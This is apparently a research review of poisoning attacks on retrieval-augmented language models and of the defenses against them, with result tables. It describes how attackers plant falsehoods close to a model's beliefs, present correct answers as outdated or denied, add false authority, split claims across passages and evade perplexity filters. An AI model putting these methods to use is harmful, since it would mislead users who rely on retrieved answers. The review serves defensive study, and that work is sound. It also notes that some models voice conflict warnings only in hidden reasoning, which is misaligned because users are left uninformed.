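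A falsehood's closeness to what the model believes may matter more when the evidence is mixed. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its own answer and one supporting a different answer, it kept its own answer 65% of the time, and about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects. They call this confirmation bias, since the model favored evidence that matched its memory. The same tendency might make a model more likely to accept a falsehood close to what it believes, but they didn't test that.

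Recent models still follow a single false passage. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed a one-sentence false claim before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The rates for Claude and GPT-5.5 fell to about 85% when the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. Telling the models to use their own knowledge had a larger effect, with rates ranging from 6% to 71% across the five models in the study.

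Jeripity Venkata attributes the earlier difference between swapped and newly written passages to coherence. But a bare sentence worked at least as well here as a full passage did for Xie and colleagues. Acceptance may depend on the absence of clues that reveal the change, rather than on the quality of the supporting evidence. The near-total acceptance also doesn't prove that these models were deceived, because a cooperative model may treat a statement in the user's message as a premise.

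*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) reports a similar effect for AI agents that read from a shared store of notes. When the store was their only source, models repeated a false note in 97% to 99% of tests if no other note contradicted it. When a true note accompanied the false one, they gave only the false value in 15% of tests, and this rose to 42% when there were three or more false notes alongside the true one.

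### Tests that vary plausibility

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) compared plausible and implausible contradictions of a model's beliefs on the same questions. For example, if a model believed that boulders from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage attributed the grooves to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party. The researchers told the model to answer from its own knowledge and included the passage as a distraction. GPT-5.2's answer matched its belief 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that belief, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly.

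This is strong evidence that plausible contradictions are harder to resist, even for a model told to ignore them. However, the plausible answers came from datasets in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer, so a model that switched to one of them wasn't always wrong. Sun and colleagues also defined plausibility by common sense and logic, not by the probability the model gave each claim.

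The effect was smaller when the model received a second passage that supported its belief. It then had to report both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 with a plausible contradiction and 66.6 with an implausible one. The score doesn't show which answer the model left out.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested falsehoods closer to those an attacker would choose. It used 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that five recent models each answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model picked the wrong option that people would most easily mistake for the truth, and other model calls turned it into a social media post, an encyclopedia-style article and a formal paper. The tested models then had to use one of these documents in a realistic task, such as drafting a leaflet.

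As the documents became more plausible, the share of replies that warned about a conflict fell from nearly all to about 25%, with a decline in all five models. Willingness to do the task rose from about 80% to nearly 100%, but almost all of the increase came from Claude Sonnet 5. The tested models rated the documents' plausibility themselves, so the ratings are a reasonable measure of how far a document is from what the models already believe, but a poor measure of what an expert would believe.

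Luo and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version that included data from Xie and colleagues. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict noticeably more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. A user who sees only the answer would miss the warnings in the reasoning.

An older benchmark, ConflictBank, produced a similar result. According to *MillStone* (2025), reasonable-seeming conflicts close to a model's knowledge confused it more than explicit errors did.

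None of these experiments tested the complete attack, in which an attacker chooses false answers using the model's own probabilities and plants them in a collection searched by a system with a prior-based defense. Wu et al., Sun et al., and Luo et al. all gave the documents directly to the model, with no defense. The results therefore suggest, but do not directly show, that falsehoods close to what the model believes would defeat Astute RAG or TrustRAG. The inference seems fairly strong, because both defenses ask the model to judge conflicts between its memory and the documents, and models got worse at this as the documents became more plausible.

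### Why fluent false text passes perplexity filters

Another kind of filter looks at the likelihood of a passage's wording. A language model goes through the passage and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The average surprise is

f = −(1/n) × Σ log p(word | earlier words)

where n is the number of words. Perplexity is e raised to the power f. Garbled text has high perplexity, while fluent text has low perplexity whether or not it is true.

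In the dose example, one false word barely changes a passage's perplexity. If a 100-word passage mentions the dose once and the model's dose probabilities stay the same in that context, replacing 20 mg with 25 mg adds log(0.6/0.15), or about 1.39, to the total surprise. Spread over 100 words, that raises perplexity by 1.4%. Even 200 mg raises it by only 6.6%. Ordinary differences in style between genuine passages are much larger, so a perplexity threshold can't separate the true passage from either false one.

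Zou and colleagues calculated perplexity for the clean and planted texts in the PoisonedRAG experiments. Any threshold that caught most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones. They suggest this is because GPT-4 wrote the false part fluently, and in the black-box version the rest is an ordinary question. Texts from the white-box version were slightly easier to detect because optimization made their wording less natural. They name a tokenizer as the tool for this calculation, but a tokenizer splits text into pieces without assigning probabilities, so it isn't clear which language model produced the scores.

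Later work supports the conclusion, though. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a filter based on GPT-2 perplexity missed 41% of PoisonedRAG texts and flagged 70% of clean texts on Natural Questions. *ADMIT* (2025) describes an attack on automated fact-checking whose planted passages closely resembled genuine evidence. Text-based detectors had limited success in telling the two apart.

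### RAGuard and rewritten poison

Cheng and colleagues designed RAGuard to get more out of perplexity:

1. It retrieves 15 passages instead of five, to bring in more genuine ones.
2. It splits each passage in two and calculates the average surprise of each half.
3. It flags the passage if the two halves differ unusually in surprise, or if either half is unusually surprising.
4. It also flags the passage if it is unusually similar to the question.
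5. It removes every flagged passage and gives the reader the five highest-ranked passages that remain.

The thresholds come from 1,000 random passages in the collection. Splitting the passage helps because the two parts of a PoisonedRAG text can differ in style. The filter therefore detects how the attacker assembled the text and does not test whether the claim is false.

The table gives the share of planted texts that each filter missed, followed by the share of clean texts it flagged.

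| Filter and attack | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text perplexity, original texts | 40.7% / 69.7% | 41.6% / 39.6% | 58.7% / 70.4% |
| RAGuard without the similarity test, original texts | 10.7% / 4.3% | 35.0% / 2.5% | 29.5% / 4.6% |
| RAGuard, original texts | 3.8% / 2.8% | 7.6% / 3.9% | 5.9% / 9.9% |
| RAGuard, texts paraphrased by GPT-4 | 4.8% / 9.7% | 6.7% / 3.9% | 6.2% / 10.0% |
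| RAGuard, texts rewritten by people | 1.7% / 5.3% | 0.8% / 6.8% | 2.3% / 9.4% |

The last two rows are the adaptive tests. In both, the aim was to make planted texts look genuine, and RAGuard still caught at least 92% of them. It caught the texts rewritten by people more often than the originals, which is surprising because the filter partly looks for awkward wording. The similarity test may have caught most of the rewritten texts, but Cheng and colleagues don't report which test caught which texts.

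Neither test used falsehoods close to what the model believes. Cheng and colleagues kept the target answers from PoisonedRAG and changed only the wording, without using feedback from the filter. A naturally written passage with a small factual error and no copy of the question would lack the features that RAGuard looks for, but it would still have to rank highly without that copy.

There are also reasons to doubt the reported figures. RAGuard removes a passage if any test flags it, so the full filter should flag at least as many clean texts as a version with fewer tests. Yet on Natural Questions the full filter flagged 2.8% of clean texts, while a version without the test for passages with one very surprising half flagged 40%. The similarity threshold is puzzling too, since almost any passage in the top 15 of millions should be closer to the question than nearly all of 1,000 random passages.

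The paper's theorem provides little assurance because it assumes the three tests fail independently, and because its published formula never guarantees accuracy above about 3% when the reader receives five passages.

### When a small error does harm

An attacker who stays close to what the model believes is limited in which falsehoods they can spread. If the model knows the subject, they can't use this method to convince people that a healthy company is bankrupt, or that a safe dose is ten times higher than it is. That would require a different approach, such as a passage that argues against the correct answer. Checking retrieved claims against the model's prior knowledge is therefore still useful against the most extreme falsehoods, even if it lets smaller ones through.

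Whether the remaining errors matter depends on the question. A dose that is 25% too high may be harmless for one drug and dangerous for another whose effective and toxic doses are close together. An answer that puts a tax deadline one week too late can lead to a penalty. If a security notice names the last vulnerable version of a program as the first safe one, users who follow it stay exposed. These answers are also hard for a model to check from memory, because nearby values look alike and the correct one may change.

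*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector for poisoned documents in a secure-coding assistant. The detector scored 92% on F1, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, when the attacker inserted unsafe instructions. Contradictions and subtly weakened advice remained hard to detect. Rewording a requirement as a suggestion changes little text and no numbers, but it may lead a programmer to skip the step.

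Numerical distance also doesn't apply to names or yes-or-no questions. If the correct answer is Miami, Fort Lauderdale is wrong even though it is nearby. Suppose a model is asked about a drug combination and gives "safe" a probability of 0.3 and "unsafe" 0.7. A planted answer of "safe" passes any cutoff up to 0.3, although it is the opposite of the correct answer.

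## Single passages that explain away the model's correct answer

An attacker can promote a falsehood that the model rates as unlikely by writing a passage that gives a reason to reject the correct answer. One such passage may be enough to change the model's output, even when honest passages outnumber it.

Without such a reason, a false passage is much less persuasive when the model also sees a correct one. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly from memory. When the false passage was the only one, the models switched to its answer 75.4% of the time. Adding a correct passage reduced this to 21.0%, with a rate of 38.1% when the false passage came first and 3.9% when it came second.

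### Four ways to discredit the correct answer

CorruptRAG presents the correct answer as outdated. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted one text per question. Each text stated that other sources gave one answer, which was the correct one, but that newer data supported the false answer. With four OpenAI readers, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions. A single black-box PoisonedRAG text, which only asserts the false answer, succeeded on 52% to 83%. On Natural Questions, adding correct material to the retrieved set cut PoisonedRAG's success from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%.

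The AuthChain attack adds apparent authority to the false answer. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote passages that connected every element of the question to the false answer, then attributed that answer to a suitable institution and gave it a recent date. Across six readers, the attack succeeded 87% of the time on HotpotQA, 82% on MS-MARCO and 78% on Natural Questions.

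In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent events that supposedly overturned the accepted answer, along with several authorities that endorsed the new one.

DenialRAG names the correct answer, denies it, and explains why earlier sources were supposedly wrong. Zhurekbay and colleagues wanted to test the common assumption among attackers that mentioning the correct answer would prompt the model to use its prior knowledge. CorruptRAG also mentions the correct answer, so the two attacks differ mainly in the reason they give for rejecting it.

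### Why a check against memory is exposed

These attacks offer an innocent explanation for a passage's conflict with the model's memory: the fact changed after training. The model would remember the same answer whether the fact had changed or the attacker was lying, so its memory can't be used to distinguish the two cases. A defense that rejected every claimed change would defeat one of the main purposes of retrieval.

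A simple calculation shows why believing such claims can be reasonable. Suppose that 5% of the facts in some field have changed since training, and that the search finds an honest report of the change in 90% of those cases. Suppose also that attackers plant a false report of change for 1% of the unchanged facts. The share of reported changes that are real is then

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 83%

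The model does better on average if it believes these reports, although it will then be wrong on every question the attacker chose. If only 0.1% of the facts had changed, about 8% of the reports would be true, and the model should usually reject them. A defense could take into account how often this kind of fact changes, and require stronger evidence to change the release year of an old film than to change a drug guideline. But instead of claiming that a fact has changed, an attacker can claim that the earlier sources were mistaken, as in DenialRAG.

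Models have trouble with this judgment even when nobody is attacking. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as treatments that doctors no longer recommend. Models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of tests, but a genuine but outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct medical answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. These rates rose to 66% and 75% when the models were told to follow the document. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5.

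Ahmed and colleagues also kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. Dates alone made little difference. Once the prompt stated explicitly when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. This suggests that large models readily act on such statements. The ones in the experiment were true, but an attacker can supply false ones.

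Favoring newer documents has a similar weakness. Ahmed and colleagues reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points with a reranker that considered document dates. But wrong dates could make the reranker favor the wrong evidence, and an attacker chooses the date on a planted page.

### Evidence that a passage can overcome known answers

Most tests of these attacks don't establish that the reader model could answer correctly without retrieval. Chang and colleagues came closest, using 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly without retrieval. They assumed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o could do the same. They replaced the correct answer in genuine documents with a false one, then compared the altered documents with and without added signs of authority.

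| Reader | One correct document per false one: plain / with authority | Three correct documents per false one: plain / with authority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.6% / 71.7% | 7.6% / 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.1% / 55.4% | 16.8% / 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% / 55.5% | 2.5% / 46.1% |

The plain false documents almost stopped working on GPT-4o when correct documents outnumbered them three to one, but those with added authority still succeeded nearly half the time. This is the strongest evidence that one passage can outweigh both the model's memory and a majority of correct documents. It is weaker evidence that authority was responsible, because a swapped answer can clash with the rest of a genuine document, and the experiment had no control that added supporting text to the false documents without appealing to authority.

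Earlier conversation can also weaken the attack. After three rounds of related discussion, AuthChain's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the discussion may have contained support for the correct answer.

### DenialRAG on eight readers

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested DenialRAG on 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, keeping only questions the system answered correctly without an attack. The attacker knew the question and the correct answer but had no access to the retriever, the reader or the other documents. The retriever passed five documents to one of eight readers from Mistral, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

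The table gives attack success with one planted document and no defense, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Reader | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 79% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% |
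| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% |

DenialRAG was the most effective of the four attacks on the two smallest models and GPT-4o-mini. On GPT-5.5, it did no better than a PoisonedRAG text that gave no reason, while CorruptRAG succeeded about twice as often. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a direct denial against its memory, but has more trouble rejecting a claim that newer information exists. That fits the argument about change since training, but the pattern isn't general, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-flash were no more vulnerable to CorruptRAG than to DenialRAG.

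Absolute success rates vary a lot between papers. On GPT-4o, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 85–89% of questions in the original tests, but on 36–57% here. AuthChain's success rate on the same reader fell from 81–88% to 38–67%. Dropping the questions the clean system got wrong probably explains part of the difference, since the remaining ones are easier to answer correctly. All these figures come from string matching, which may inflate them most for DenialRAG and CorruptRAG because both give the reader two competing answers to discuss.

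Zhurekbay and colleagues measured the effect of the denial by removing or changing one part of the passage at a time and testing each version on four readers. The full passage succeeded 75% of the time on average, and a version that asserted the false answer without denying the correct one succeeded 58% of the time, so the denial adds about 17 points (12 to 19, depending on the reader). A single sentence of denial in place of the full explanation provides most of that gain, with a success rate of 71%. A denial that didn't name the correct answer succeeded 67% of the time. But most of the attack's success comes from asserting a false answer in a relevant passage, which any corpus poisoning attack does.

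Adding genuine passages didn't weaken the attack much. When the planted passage was one of 20 on Natural Questions, the attack still succeeded 93% of the time with Mistral 7B and 83% with Llama 3.1 8B. With five passages, success stayed between 89% and 95% wherever the planted one appeared, whereas order had a strong effect in MisleadQA. Many of the other passages may not have contained the correct answer, though, so these tests don't show that DenialRAG can succeed against 19 passages that directly contradict the planted one.

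### What the defenses stopped

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defenses on six of the readers. Paraphrasing rewrites the user's question before the search, and InstructRAG prompts the reader to evaluate the documents critically. The other three are TrustRAG, RobustRAG and Astute RAG. The table gives DenialRAG's success, again averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Reader | No defense | Paraphrasing | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | Astute RAG |
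|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 81% | 87% | 56% | 24% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 78% | 79% | 51% | 26% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 76% | 48% | 49% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 61% | 20% | 41% | 14% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 60% | 22% | 41% | 20% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52% | 46% | 23% | 26% | 7% | 51% |

RobustRAG, which reads each passage separately, was the best defense for every reader except GPT-5.2. The attacker's choice of explanation made little difference to it. Averaged over the six readers, each of the four attacks succeeded 18% to 20% of the time against RobustRAG, compared with 53% to 76% without a defense. Zhurekbay and colleagues don't report how many questions the defended systems answered correctly. Voting tests by Li and colleagues showed that this protection can greatly reduce accuracy when there is no attack, and an attacker could also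 return to flooding.

Astute RAG's results depend mostly on the reader model. With GPT-5.2, it cut DenialRAG's success rate from 69% to 8% and CorruptRAG's from 84% to 6%. So a strong model can reject a claimed correction or update when the system makes it compare the claim with its prior knowledge. Astute RAG had almost no effect with DeepSeek-V4-flash and a small effect with GPT-5-mini.

Even the GPT-5.2 result doesn't show that the system can tell false updates from true ones. The benchmarks mostly contain settled facts, so a system that rejected every claimed update would do equally well. A fair test would include recent changes that the model doesn't know about and measure how many of them it accepts, but none of the experiments on these attacks did this.

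The TrustRAG column is harder to interpret. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that TrustRAG's filter struggles when a passage explains why it conflicts with the model's memory. But TrustRAG reduced DenialRAG's average success from 76% to 44%, and reduced PoisonedRAG's only from 53% to 50%, even though the PoisonedRAG text explained nothing. These figures also conflict with TrustRAG's original tests. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, Zhou and colleagues reported 9% success for a single PoisonedRAG passage, while Zhurekbay and colleagues reported 47%. String matching, which hid TrustRAG's benefit in Dahal and Xiong's tests, may explain some of the gap.

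It is also unclear whether an explanation weakens memory-based defenses or just makes the attack stronger to begin with. In tests by Chang and colleagues, Astute RAG cut the average success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text from 54% to 11%, and that of a single AuthChain text, which adds claims of authority, from 82% to 33%. It stopped about four fifths of the PoisonedRAG attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only three fifths of the AuthChain ones. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, it stopped about two fifths of both. More AuthChain attacks than PoisonedRAG attacks got past the defense in both sets of tests, but only the results from Chang and colleagues suggest that AuthChain made the defense itself less effective.

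### The evidence for ToxicRAG

ToxicRAG's published results include no tests against defenses, so they don't show whether a causal story can defeat TrustRAG or Astute RAG. Without a defense, the attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions across four reader models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. It matched or beat the best competing attack in all twelve combinations of reader model and benchmark, with a lead of up to 11 percentage points.

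The conditions were unusually favorable to the attacker because Lu and colleagues searched small samples of the benchmarks instead of the full collections. The Natural Questions sample had only 115 to 127 honest passages, alongside 100 planted ones, one for each question. Planted passages made up 47% of the average retrieved set, although most had been written for other questions. An attacker who planted one passage in a collection of millions would face quite different conditions.

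ToxicRAG's advantage over other attacks is also uncertain. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, it succeeded 88% of the time in the main experiment and 71% in a later one with the same stated settings. That 17-point difference is larger than any of its leads over competing attacks. Lu and colleagues ran each experiment once and acknowledge that the attacks may have faced different questions. Their results show that a causal story can mislead small reader models, but they don't show that it works better than calling the correct answer outdated.

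### InceptionRAG and false conclusions from two passages

A check on individual claims may fail if no planted passage contains the false claim. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the claim between two passages. One gives the false answer for an invented subject, and the other states that the invented subject and the real one share a property. The model has to combine them to reach the false conclusion. Both passages also include short phrases that present them as authoritative, and the attacker optimizes these phrases by querying the target system.

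With two planted passages among ten, the attack succeeded 88% of the time on Natural Questions, 90% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the reader. Five filters gave uneven protection:

| Filter | What it removes | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVFilter | Passages that receive unusually high attention from the model | 72% | 75% | 60% |
| FilterRAG | Passages with too many of the question's terms | 41% | 15% | 57% |
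| ReliabilityRAG's consistency graph | Passages that contradict the largest consistent group | 57% | 79% | 76% |
| RAGForensics | Passages that a language model judges harmful | 48% | 51% | 54% |
| RAGDefender | Groups of similar passages | 29% | 24% | 42% |

None of these filters uses the model's prior knowledge, so the results aren't direct evidence about Astute RAG or TrustRAG. But they are relevant to the known gap in ReliabilityRAG's proof, which doesn't cover passages that mislead only in combination.

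The attack depends less on reasoning than its name suggests. Without the optimized phrases, the two passages succeeded only 42%, 66% and 40% of the time on the three benchmarks. Finding the phrases took about 4,000 queries to the target system, and the attacker could then make up to 25 attempts for each question. An operator might notice that activity, whereas DenialRAG only requires the attacker to be able to add a document to the system.

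Voting over separately read passages prevents the two from working together. Zhang and colleagues found that this reduced attack success across readers and benchmarks but noticeably lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, where ordinary questions require the reader to combine facts from several passages.

### Stronger and newer readers

InceptionRAG worked better on more capable models. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 46% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 88% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, probably because the smaller model often failed to connect the two passages. DenialRAG worked less well on more capable models. Its average success fell from 83.5% on the four cheaper readers to 53.2% on the four that Zhurekbay and colleagues class as frontier models. CorruptRAG's success fell less, from 76.5% to 64.7%.

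Newer models aren't consistently more resistant, even when they come from the same company. DenialRAG succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-4o, 69% on GPT-5.2 and 40% on GPT-5.5. Resistance to one kind of reason also doesn't carry over to another, since GPT-5.5 resisted AuthChain and DenialRAG much better than it resisted CorruptRAG.

Few results cover 2026 frontier models. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 without defenses and DeepSeek-V4-flash with and without them. None of the experiments on these five attacks used a Claude or GPT-6 model as the reader. Wang, Chu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help build or check the MisleadQA questions, but didn't test either model on those questions. These experiments therefore don't directly show how the current leading models respond when a planted passage calls their correct answer outdated.

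## Experiments on questions the model cannot answer from memory

A passage that explains away the correct answer has to overcome the model's prior knowledge, except on no-prior questions, where training left the model with no usable knowledge of the subject. An attacker who expects a prior-based defense can therefore look for such questions instead of writing more persuasive passages.

### Which questions lack a prior

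Questions about events after the end of training are the clearest example. *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides these events into facts that have changed, such as the latest winner of a prize, and facts that are new, such as the specifications of a phone released after training. The model has no information about the new phone's processor, but it may confidently name an earlier prize winner.

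Private records, such as contracts and internal company reports, rarely appear in training data, and invented names never do. If an attacker makes up a product or an organization, the attacker's own pages may be the only ones about it.

Obscure subjects are harder to define, since a model may know a little about them. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, introduced the PopQA questions to study this, and found that models' accuracy fell as the subject became less popular. Newer measurements by Wang and colleagues show a similar pattern:

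| Question set | Mistral Nemo (12B), closed-book | Mistral Large (128B), closed-book | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, closed-book / with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 67.8% | 79.5% | 82.0% / 76.7% |
| Natural Questions (general) | 29.8% | 46.8% | 47.1% / 44.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 34.3% | 43.7% | 50.4% / 58.0% |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 23.0% | 24.7% | 29.8% / 36.0% |

The larger Mistral model, with about ten times as many parameters, gained 17 points on Natural Questions but less than two on PopQA. Retrieval slightly lowered Claude's accuracy on the two sets of general questions and raised it on the two specialized ones. Retrieval therefore helped most where the model was least able to check the retrieved text against its memory. These models date from 2024, and current ones probably know more about obscure subjects, but training on public data cannot teach a model about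 private records or events after its training.

### What memory contributes in each case

Suppose the retrieved set has one passage with the correct answer, one planted passage and three irrelevant ones, and the defense counts the closed-book answer as one more vote:

| Closed-book answer | Votes for the correct answer | Votes for the planted answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | Correct answer wins |
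| None | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Wrong, and different from the planted answer | 1 | 1 | Three-way tie with the model's own error |
| Wrong, and the same as the planted answer | 1 | 2 | Planted answer wins |

Astute RAG and TrustRAG weigh evidence instead of counting votes, but they use the model's memory in a similar way. In the second row, if the search finds no passage with the correct answer, nothing contradicts the planted passage.

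Both defenses let the model respond "I don't know." When Wang and colleagues allowed Claude to write at most one passage from memory, it wrote 0.69 per question on average, so it wrote none for about 31% of questions. Writing none is right when the model can't answer from memory, but it leaves the defense with only the retrieved passages. Wang and colleagues also tested Astute RAG on a benchmark where every retrieved passage was unhelpful. Its accuracy came close to that of the model without retrieval, which is a good result when the model can answer from memory but doesn't help when it can't.

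Claude also often guesses confidently. It wrote a passage for 69% of the questions, but its closed-book accuracy was 54.5%. It therefore probably wrote a wrong passage for at least 14% of the questions, although the two figures come from different prompts.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage named Zachary Levi, and one retrieved passage seemed to agree. Four other retrieved passages correctly named Jason Lee, and Astute RAG chose that answer. A question about an obscure film might have only one good passage, which the defense could discard for disagreeing with the others, even without an attacker.

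A system could try to recognize guesses by the model's confidence. Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions. The most obvious signal, average log-probability, was higher for wrong closed-book answers (−3.67) than for right ones (−4.79). Sampling five answers worked better, but the most common answer still made up 67% of the samples when the model couldn't answer from memory, compared with 89% when it could.

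Li and colleagues then built a router that has the model answer from memory when a signal suggests it can, and otherwise filters the passages with CoordGuard. Perfect information about which questions the model could answer from memory would have raised accuracy under attack from 21.6% to 28.2%. With either of the two signals they tested, accuracy stayed at about 22%.

Dahal and Xiong found that a memory-based defense can also lead the model to the attacker's answer. They tested TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one planted passage per question. Based on string matching, TrustRAG appeared to remove the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduce it into 20 others. They checked these responses by hand and confirmed 16 of the removals but only six of the introductions. Those six might be guesses that matched the planted claim, but they didn't trace the cause.

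### Attack success when the reader doesn't know the answer

Li and colleagues separate known from unknown questions most directly. They call a question unknown if the reader answers it wrongly without retrieval. The table shows attack success on HotpotQA questions where at least one planted passage reached the reader. The CoCoA method balances the model's memory against the passages as the model generates each word.

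| System | All questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 73.5% | 75.6% |
| RobustRAG | 75.1% | 76.2% |
| CoCoA | 72.2% | 77.2% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage only | 42.9% | 40.4% |
| CoordGuard, always filtering | 30.9% | 24.2% |

For the undefended reader, the two columns differ by only two points. The gap between known and unknown questions must be larger, because the first column includes both. Even so, knowing the answer apparently gave this small reader little protection by itself. CoCoA, the only method in the table designed to use the model's memory, has the largest increase on unknown questions.

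The similarity filters did slightly better on unknown questions, including on Natural Questions, where CoordGuard's always-filter mode held attack success to 16.7% overall and 13.8% on unknown questions. Since the reader could answer 15.5% of the questions from memory, these figures imply a success rate of about a third on the known ones. This may be because well-known subjects have more honest passages that resemble one another, which makes CoordGuard more likely to remove the wrong group. Similarity filters don't use the model's memory, so there is no obvious reason for them to do worse on questions it cannot answer from memory.

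The "unknown" group combines questions the model had no answer to with questions it guessed wrongly on, so these results can't separate the two cases. The same Qwen model was also the main reader and generated the false answers for the attack, so some of those answers may have matched the reader's own wrong guesses.

Neither the TrustRAG paper nor the Astute RAG paper splits attack success in this way, but Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG using reader models with different amounts of prior knowledge. The first three rows below come from their HotpotQA tests with one planted passage. The last row comes from Li and colleagues, who reran TrustRAG on Natural Questions with three planted passages. In each pair, the first figure is for TrustRAG's clustering stage alone and the second is for the full system, which also uses the model's memory.

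| Reader | Closed-book accuracy | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 46% / 6% | 76% / 84% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57% | 54% / 13% | 74% / 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 47% / 18% | 70% / 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.5% | 31.3% / 27.0% | 29.9% / 21.7% |

The memory stage helped less when the reader model had less prior knowledge. For Qwen, it reduced attack success by about four points but lowered clean accuracy by eight. The comparison is imperfect because the readers also differ in reasoning ability, and the last row uses different questions and more planted passages. Still, the reversal in clean accuracy is what one would expect if the model's poor prior knowledge were overriding good evidence. Jung and colleagues found a more extreme effect on fictional questions, where TrustRAG discarded nearly all the retrieved documents.

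Zhou and colleagues also removed the passage that TrustRAG generates from the model's memory but kept the rest of the system. With Llama 3.1 8B and one planted passage, attack success rose from 9% to 34% on Natural Questions, from 18% to 32% on HotpotQA and from 11% to 35% on MS-MARCO. With two or more planted passages, it rose by no more than ten points because clustering had already removed most of the planted passages. This roughly simulates a question the model cannot answer from memory, but it probably understates the problem because the model could still use its prior knowledge when comparing the passages and writing the final answer.

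TrustRAG's 83% accuracy at its highest poisoning setting on Natural Questions doesn't clearly show that the model answered from memory, because genuine passages could have supplied many of the correct answers. Zhou and colleagues planted five passages, enough to fill the top five results, but the planted texts didn't contain the question and made up only 48% of the retrieved passages. On HotpotQA, 99% of the retrieved passages were planted, and the filter removed nearly all of them. Llama still answered 67% of questions correctly, far above its closed-book accuracy of 38%, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain where the extra correct answers came from.

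Tan and colleagues state that Astute RAG and TrustRAG are less effective when the model lacks the knowledge to recognize planted text. They don't split their results by what the model knows. However, Astute RAG lowered the clean accuracy of Mistral 7B, a weaker model, from 61% to 48% on Natural Questions and from 55% to 35% on HotpotQA, whereas it raised Claude's. Small models are also worse at following Astute RAG's multi-step instructions, so limited knowledge may not be the only reason.

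### Letting the model use its own knowledge

*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model notices false evidence when it is free to use what it knows. The experiments used GraphRAG, which turns a document collection into a network of entities and the relations between them. The attack plants a false relation that several questions depend on. For example, a false statement about how a piece of malware works can corrupt answers about both detecting and removing it.

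Under GraphRAG's standard instructions, the model must leave out information that the retrieved material doesn't support. Liang and colleagues removed that restriction and repeated the attack on four sets of about 300 questions that each required at least two linked facts. They counted any wrong answer as a success, even if the attacker hadn't chosen it.

| Question set | Attack success, standard instructions | Change when the model could use its own knowledge |
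|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (general knowledge) | 91.1% | −2.1 points |
| Geography | 81.1% | −2.2 points |
| Medicine | 83.5% | −5.8 points |
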